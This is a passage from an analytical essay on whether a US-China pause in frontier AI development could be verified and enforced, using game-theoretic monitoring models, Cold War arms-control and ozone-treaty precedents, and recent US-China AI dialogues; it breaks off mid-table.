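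### Whether verification is impossible

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported David Sacks's claim that China's compliance with any AI commitment would be impossible to verify, unlike Soviet compliance during the Cold War. Sacks has a strong case for a pause that starts immediately. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules for what data centres compute, and the equipment that might change this would take serious work to build.

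But "any commitment" is too broad. States can already verify some kinds of cooperation, such as pooling resources for a joint project, and they can see many large data centres being built. Sacks also treats a shortage of equipment and preparation as permanent. If Harack and colleagues are right, governments could make data-centre rules verifiable within a few years by investing in the technology, and those that refuse to invest because they think verification is impossible will help to prevent it.

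There are doubts on the Chinese side too. Before Xi's planned visit to Washington that month, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies.

Sacks did not say how reliable verification would have to be. A government that wants near-certainty will reject a system that catches only one violation in three, even though such a system might deter cheating.

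### The gamble a cheater takes

Gan calculates how much monitoring is needed to deter a secret advance. In the model, two countries consider a 36-month pause during which they continue safety research but stop making their AI more capable. The follower starts six months behind the leader. The game covers a single review period, in which each country chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret.

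The countries first agree on a level of monitoring, m, and both pay for it. This is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w).

A country that cheats therefore gets P if inspectors expose it in time and the other country restarts its programme, and T otherwise. As in the one-round example, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches (T − R) / (T − P), or about 32 percent, which is also the minimum weight on the future under grim trigger.

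For a 32 percent chance of detection, m × w has to be about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m is then 0.032, which means that inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a violation. Inspections this slow can deter because the cheater cannot know whether it will be caught within the window.

Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 × m, which limits m to 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 / w. The two limits meet when the window, w, is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

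Governments may want inspections to catch cheating as well as deter it. Even if both countries paid the full 1.5, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of finding a violation within a 12-month window. A government that accepts at most a 10 percent chance of a successful breakout would need about 0.19 findings per month. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Sacks could therefore accept all of Gan's numbers and still oppose the pause for fear that China would cheat even when the odds were against it.

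### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader, and copying the leader's ideas accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer.

During a pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that it takes four times as much computing power to double the speed of research at a given level of AI. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The response window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI stays the same:

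| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, each country's payoff from a monitored pause is lower than the 1.0 it gets from racing. Monitoring could still deter cheating in month 24, but both countries would refuse to pay for it.

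Inspections that are fast enough at the start of the pause can also become too slow later. Suppose inspectors take ten months to detect a violation. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, so they detect it in time. If it starts a year later, it needs only 8.6 months, and they would discover the violation after the follower had overtaken the leader.

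Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, and cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. By then, the pause is too close to its scheduled end for a secret project to catch up before it ends. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the window on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

Slow decisions also leave less time for detection. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the last date for detection moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. The date also moves to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

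Gan uses the model to test Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. On the main numbers, cooperation would stop being worth its cost less than a third of the way through those five years. (Joint safety research and limits on hardware could extend the period, as the later section on building an agreement explains.)

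### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A follower with more computing power of its own depends less on copying, so it does not slow down as much when it approaches the leader. Gan varies this while keeping the follower six months behind:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Its own research speed relative to the leader's | Months to catch a paused leader | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
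|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 0% | 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | Never |

When states have equal computing power, deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let them begin an agreement, because 4.4 months is longer than the reduced critical window of 3.45 months. By Gan's formula, the agreement would last only about five months.

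The actual gap between American and Chinese models is about seven months, close to the six Gan assumes. But the 81 percent figure is inferred from assumed catch-up times. If Chinese companies depend less on American ideas, the United States would have less time to respond than the main example suggests.

If both countries have equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Monitoring cannot deter a country that expects even the smallest lead to be decisive. Cooperation between equals is possible until month 12.4 if a lead must equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, but it is never possible if six months is enough.

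The last date also depends on how each country expects to fare in a race. In the main example, each expects half of the control over advanced AI if both race. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from mutual restraint and more reason to gamble on a breakout, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. The American lead therefore gives the United States more time to catch a Chinese violation, but it can also give China more reason to commit one.

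### When restarting is too dangerous to be a credible threat

Monitoring deters nobody unless the country that discovers cheating would restart its own programme, which again requires P to be higher than S. In Gan's terms, the share of control that a country expects to recover has to be worth more than the extra cost and danger of racing:

- Restarting recovers half of the control, worth 2. With a 60 percent chance of survival, this has an expected value of 1.2.
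- Racing costs 0.6 more than pausing. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which puts another 0.2 of survival value at risk. The total is 0.8.

Restarting is therefore worth 0.4 more than waiting, which equals the difference between P and S. But these chances of catastrophe are much lower than those in Gan's simulation of the race. In that simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause that both countries keep.

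With an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. A country that stays paused loses at most 0.2, even if its rival's project is certain to end in disaster, so it has no reason to restart. The rival knows this and does not fear the consequences of being caught cheating, so better inspections cannot solve the problem.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. In the simulation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. The agreement would have to last through its first six months without a credible punishment.

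A lower risk of catastrophe does not necessarily make cooperation easier. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race has a 28 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. Cooperation is possible only until month 0.1 at the usual monitoring cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost. Gan's agreement works best when a race is dangerous enough to justify paying for inspections but not so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival win.

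### How far to trust the dates

The dates come from assumed payoffs and an assumed cost of monitoring. Nobody knows what a finding per month would cost, and halving or doubling that number determines whether an agreement lasts almost three years or never begins. The shrinking window is a more reliable result, because it follows from computing power growing while the visible gap stays fixed.

Gan also assumes that the leader's own window stays fixed at 12 months, but American computing power would grow during a pause too, so China would have less and less time to respond to a secret American project. If such a project becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

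The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. If there were a 10 percent chance of a false finding restarting the race between two complying countries, restraint would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. The chance of detection needed for deterrence would rise from 32 to 39 percent, and the critical window from 6.89 to about 9.8 months. The follower's window falls below 9.8 months around month 8, so a modest error rate could cut the life of the agreement by more than half.

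Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections use no resources but could endanger the state that admits them. Real inspections would both use resources and expose secrets, so a government worried about its secrets might withdraw well before the dates in Gan's tables.

The model covers only one review period, during which a cheater cannot stop its project and hide the evidence, and the two countries cannot renegotiate. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each country would have future gains to protect. The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the countries agree. A treaty that restricted new chips would slow that growth, so the window would shorten more slowly.

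## What agreements between nuclear rivals show

In Gan's main example, a state has at most 12 months to discover and respond to a secret AI project. Governments have often caught each other breaking arms agreements, but they have rarely discovered and responded to a violation that quickly. Since the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have agreed to limit missiles, missile defences, nuclear tests and biological weapons. Moscow secretly violated some of these agreements, and Washington withdrew from others.

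### Launchers, radars and satellites

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement, one of the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze each side's launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about the number that side already had or was building. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries went on to add thousands.

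The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, let each side defend only two areas against missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. A state that could defend its whole territory might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through those defenses.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side watched the other by satellite and promised not to hide what the other needed to see to check compliance. A joint commission discussed complaints in private. When Soviet officials objected that covers over some American missile silos blocked the view, the United States eventually made the covers smaller.

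The commission could not settle a more serious dispute. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, to limit their use in guiding a nationwide defence. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Washington protested for six years but stayed in the treaty. It eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the radar.

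That is a rare case of a great power reversing a breach under pressure. The pressure worked partly because the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty and the United States could safely wait, since an unfinished radar with no network of interceptors gave the Soviet Union no protection.

The ABM Treaty ended through legal withdrawal rather than cheating. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, so he gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia then declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, had also broken down as one side responded to the other. It never took effect, but both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking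 them, and in November 1986 the United States exceeded one by arming an extra bomber with cruise missiles.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

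Russia later developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of breaching the treaty in 2014, about six years after the missile was reportedly tested. Russia denied any breach and made counter-accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute.

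In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved and began research on a missile of its own. It left the treaty on August 2, 2019, and tested a formerly banned missile 16 days later. It left partly because of China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the kind of missiles it banned, so American commanders had their own reasons to want the limits lifted.

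### The end of New START

The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, with compliance checked by satellites, inspections and regular exchanges of data. It took effect in 1994 and ran its full term, until 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

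In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's caps. The United States responded by withholding its own data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both countries said they were still observing the caps, although neither could check the other as well as before.

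New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired. According to The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin's offer to extend New START nuclear treaty*, Trump turned the offer down, called New START a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated," and proposed a new treaty. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

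Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides talked. Those six months ended in August. By late September, Moscow was complaining that negotiations on a replacement had not begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

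On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers, in Shenzhen. Their declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Lotz (2026) found no specific reductions in it and no timetable for negotiations (*Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

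China is the main obstacle to a successor treaty. Trump wants China included in any new agreement, but Beijing refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Beijing wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. The American lead in AI creates the same problem for negotiating limits on AI.

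### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people took part, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

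Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme from an accident and from defectors. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. The British and American governments raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to wreck his reforms or the arms treaties under negotiation. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits ended within a few years and its military laboratories stayed closed to them.

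No state imposed a serious penalty, and the convention still has no inspections. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching a determined cheat, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Of these cases, the convention is probably the closest to an unverified AI agreement. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike from above, and a data centre looks the same whatever its chips are computing. Even a programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for more than a decade, so AI inspectors could not count on whistleblowers to come forward within a year.

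### Pausing nuclear tests

Two pauses in nuclear testing restricted the development of weapons rather than their ownership. The first began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, without a binding agreement, while they negotiated a ban. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded more than 50 devices in about ten weeks, including the largest bomb in history.

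The United States resumed testing within about two weeks, the fastest response in any of these cases, but its first tests were small and underground. It did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962, because it had let its preparations lapse while the Soviet Union secretly prepared. In Gan's model, a restart delay of only two months shortens a workable AI agreement by eight months.

The second pause has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has 179 parties but is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it are not parties. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States and China among the nine. Russia withdrew its ratification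 in 2023.

Even so, states have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. Floyd (2026), who heads the treaty's organisation, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that its network of more than 300 stations and laboratories can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected every test that North Korea declared.

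A state might hide a larger test by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the bomb in a big underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. State Department official Christopher Yeaw cites suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations to test on an "equal basis" (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*).

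If the United States resumed nuclear testing to punish China, it might help China more than hurt it. The United States has conducted over 1,000 tests and China 45, so China has more to learn from new ones. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Because a pause in testing protects the leading country's advantage in knowledge, that country's threat to resume testing is less believable.

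China accepted this arrangement only after finishing a last series of tests in 1996, when it presumably had the designs it needed. This is a mildly hopeful precedent for AI, because a country that is behind may agree to stop as long as what it already has is good enough.

### How governments respond to a breach

The injured side generally protested and, if that failed, stopped restraining itself:

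| Agreement | What happened | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing pause, 1958 | Soviet Union resumes in 1961 | United States resumes in two weeks | Pause ends |
| ABM Treaty | Soviet radar, found in 1983 | Protest, refusal to conclude a new treaty | Soviet Union gives way in 1989 |
| ABM Treaty | American withdrawal, 2002 | Russia abandons START II | Treaty ends |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet programme, 1970s on | Mostly private protest | Russia admits it in 1992 |
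| INF Treaty | Russian missile, tests from about 2008 | Protest, minor export limits, withdrawal | Treaty ends in 2019 |
| New START | Russian suspension, 2023 | United States withholds the same data | Limits lapse in 2026 |

Nuclear rivals have rarely imposed ordinary penalties on each other for violating agreements. The U.S. export limits of 2017 fell on two companies that could do without American parts. The United States had more success when it refused to conclude a new treaty because of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but such a refusal works only if the violator wants something that only the injured side can give.

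The remaining option is to match the violation, as a country would by resuming the AI race. Governments have carried out this threat, but slowly. The United States withdrew about 11 years after Russia first tested its missile. Part of the delay came from detection and part from reluctance, since the United States spent five of those years arguing publicly with Russia after concluding that Russia was violating the treaty. If governments were as slow to respond to violations of an AI agreement, it would fail even with excellent inspectors.

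### What compliance proves

Despite these breaches, governments keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a reason to stop thinking about treaties in terms of punishment. They argued that states negotiate treaties that suit them, and that their officials then routinely follow the rules. When a state falls short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes. Talks, openness and technical help can deal with these, whereas sanctions are expensive and rarely used.

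The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance is high and punishment rare, but they saw a selection effect. Governments avoid signing treaties they would be tempted to break, so most treaties require little that the parties would not have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need more enforcement.

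Gan's payoffs can illustrate the argument. Suppose a treaty covers only a share of what each state could do in a race, and that the gains from keeping it and from cheating on it both grow in proportion to that share. If the chance of punishment is 35 percent, the figures are:

| Share of the race covered | Both comply | Cheat on a complying rival | Gain from cheating | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
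| 10% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.10 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 3.20 | 0.70 | 2.0 |

At 10 percent, an embarrassing exposure might be punishment enough. But such a treaty also brings only 0.15 more than an open race.

A high rate of compliance across all treaties can therefore hide a poor rate among the deep ones. If 90 of 100 treaties are shallow, and states keep 98 percent of the shallow ones and half of the deep ones, they keep about 93 percent overall.

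Several of the arms control cases support Downs and colleagues' argument. SALT froze launchers near the numbers both sides had planned and did not limit warheads. The United States had given up biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and the Soviet Union, which still wanted them, cheated. Russia and the United States seem to have respected New START's caps for almost six years without inspections, but neither could expand its deployed forces quickly or urgently needed to.

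The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain. It abolished a class of modern weapons, the Soviet side gave up more than twice as many as the American side, and compliance lasted for about 20 years. Chayes and Chayes could fairly point to its inspectors and routines. Yet the treaty had an enforcement mechanism of a sort. The United States had begun putting missiles in Europe in 1983 in answer to Soviet ones, and everybody knew that it could do so again. Gorbachev also wanted a smaller military burden, which lowered the temptation to cheat. The treaty's routines and discussions did not stop a later Russian government that saw the missiles of China and other neighbours and wanted its own back.

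Management worked on the silo covers, where the problem was a misunderstanding that both sides wanted to clear up. It did nothing about Biopreparat, where the Soviet Union understood its obligations and was able to meet them. The Krasnoyarsk radar was an intermediate case, in which years of patient complaint succeeded only once the Soviet Union stood to lose something by refusing.

An agreement to stop developing the most advanced AI would be deeper than any of these treaties, so high compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would keep such an agreement. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, discussed in the next section, is a better counterexample to the pessimists than anything in arms control.

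### Giving up a weapon that has no substitute

Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors wrote in a 2024 paper on AI governance that major powers have no clear record of forgoing a powerful military technology that has no substitute.

The obvious counterexamples tend not to meet the last condition. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it still had thousands of nuclear weapons, which are more predictable and deter at least as well. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, but both sides kept missiles of the same ranges on ships and aircraft. The United States and Russia have destroyed their declared stocks of chemical weapons, which modern armies had found of limited use against each other, though the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England indicated that Russia had secretly kept some nerve agents. States that stopped testing nuclear weapons could still use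 data from old tests and, later, computer simulations.

South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear weapons around 1990, although it had no ally to protect it. But it was not a major power, and the threats it had built them against were fading. Germany and Japan are major economies that could build nuclear weapons but have American protection instead.

The ABM Treaty comes closest to a counterexample to the argument of Emery-Xu and co-authors. Only missile defence can protect a city from a missile already in the air, yet for 30 years both superpowers agreed to leave almost all of their cities undefended. The treaty can still fit the argument, because neither side had a defence that worked well enough to count as powerful, and each had retaliation as another way to prevent an attack. The United States withdrew when it thought the technology had become more promising and the enemies it worried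 about had become smaller.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb and would have been outvoted in any dispute, rejected the plan.

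So the claim still stands, but the evidence for it is limited. There are few major powers and few weapons of this kind, so there have been few chances to give one up. The reasoning may also be somewhat circular, because once a state has abandoned a weapon, it is easy to find something that served in its place.

Whether the claim applies to AI depends on what states would still have during a pause. Two states that stopped short of superintelligence would keep their nuclear weapons and today's AI for their armies and economies. A government that thinks these meet its needs would have a substitute for superintelligence. The historical record is discouraging if a government instead expects superintelligence to overpower everything else, because it would then have no substitute.

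### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Neither side in nuclear arms control could win by cheating a little, an advantage that an AI agreement may lack. With 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, another 150 hidden away would not have let either destroy the other's submarines, so the victim could take years to respond and lose almost nothing. The states in these cases could respond slowly partly because they had second-strike forces. If a secret lead in AI can be decisive, responding that slowly would destroy the agreement. Fearon suspects that such a lead would not be decisive, in which case the nuclear record is a better guide.

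Nuclear weapons were also easier to count than AI systems are. Silos and submarines are large, few and useless for anything else, and a missile that a state has not tested is not much of a threat. An AI model is a file, and AI chips also have ordinary uses. The agreements that limited such dual-use activity were the least successful. Under a test ban, the explosions that escape detection are small, and the tester learns relatively little from them, but an undetected AI project might be the most important one.

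In other ways, an AI agreement would be easier to enforce than the Biological Weapons Convention. The chip supply gives the two governments a chokepoint that the Convention's makers never had. Private companies, whose employees change jobs and talk, do most of the AI work in the United States, so an American programme on the scale of Biopreparat would be hard to keep secret. China might find secrecy easier, which could be one more reason for Washington to hesitate over an agreement.

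### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials wanted to discuss risks and Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their countries' first joint commitment of this kind. Both sides gave up almost nothing by agreeing, since the United States had already stated the same policy in 2022 and it is hard to think of a leader who would want to hand that decision to AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump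 and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they promised to hold further sessions and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the term "artificial intelligence", while the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said both sides had agreed to use it.

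Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events, then settle on a threshold for passing the reports on. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in tense periods and that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

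If it works, the channel could make other punishments safer to threaten. A government whose systems are attacked by a runaway agent might mistake the attack for sabotage, and a quick call could correct the error. In the earlier sabotage example, halving the 10 percent chance of mistakenly hitting a complying rival would lower the success rate needed for deterrence from 64 to 59 percent. The gain is modest, but neither side would have to slow down to get it.

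The next session was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, but no news of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place.

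The most far-reaching understanding, on military AI, is also the least documented. Bessent told the television channel CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that, besides keeping humans involved in military decisions, the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's summary, in which Xi urges the two countries to keep AI under human control, with no mention of the military.

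Taken literally, this understanding would require a real sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has been using AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and requiring a human to approve each decision slows the process. But the wording lets each side comply while doing much as it likes. A commander who presses a button every time the machine recommends a strike is arguably "involved", and nobody has defined a major action. An outsider could also hardly tell afterwards whether a person or a program chose the target.

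None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build:

| Agreement | What it requires | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nuclear command, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Almost nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks and warnings, not yet defined | Some secrecy |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | Possibly some speed in war |

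All four are shallow on the scale that Downs and colleagues use. Years of compliance by both governments would be weak evidence that they would keep a pause. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must stay ahead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a second report from the same Taiwanese site, *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

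Shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere later that summer. SALT followed nine years after the hotline, and the INF Treaty, which stationed inspectors at the gates of missile factories, followed after 24. Governments that expect superintelligence within a few years would have to make the same progress much faster.

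## Building an agreement that is worth keeping

A treaty depends less on punishment if its terms make cheating unattractive. The economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing when each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. He argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties succeed when they meet this test, and Gan applies the same test to a pause in AI development.

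### What the Montreal Protocol got right

Barrett's best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country would have liked the others to pay to replace these chemicals. The protocol gave countries a reason to join by banning trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund agreed in 1990 paid their additional costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations now belongs, and the world has phased out almost all of the original chemicals.

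A trade ban gets stronger as more countries join. Suppose joining would leave a country 0.3 worse off after counting the benefit of its own cuts, and trade with each member is worth 0.02. With ten members, the country would lose only 0.2 in trade by staying out, so it stays out. With 20 members, it would lose 0.4, so it joins. The tipping point is 15 members. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries did not have to risk going first, because the treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

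Two large nuclear powers have had trouble complying. In 1995, Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members limited its exports of them and offered money to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could survive a five-year violation, but an AI agreement might not.

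The same approach did not carry over to climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions, and the United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but it could refuse to accept another target. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew without penalty. A threat to ban trade would have been hard to believe, because almost every product takes energy to make. CFCs were an easier problem, since few companies made them and substitutes were within reach. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States, the largest producer, even if it acted alone, so it hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

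Like CFCs, AI chips are made by few companies. But superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and the United States and China are so large that shutting either out of trade would be expensive. An agreement between them would have to reduce what a state gains by cheating (T), increase what it gains by complying (R), or limit what it loses when its rival cheats (S).

### Giving a cheater a smaller head start

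In Gan's table, a state that races alone ends up with sole control over advanced AI. Suppose that an agreement set its limits so low that a secret project could win only part of that control before the other side responded. Gan's formula then gives these payoffs, with R still at 2.5 and P at 1.0:

| Cheater's share of control | T | S | What each state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.20 | 0.60 | To race whatever the other does |
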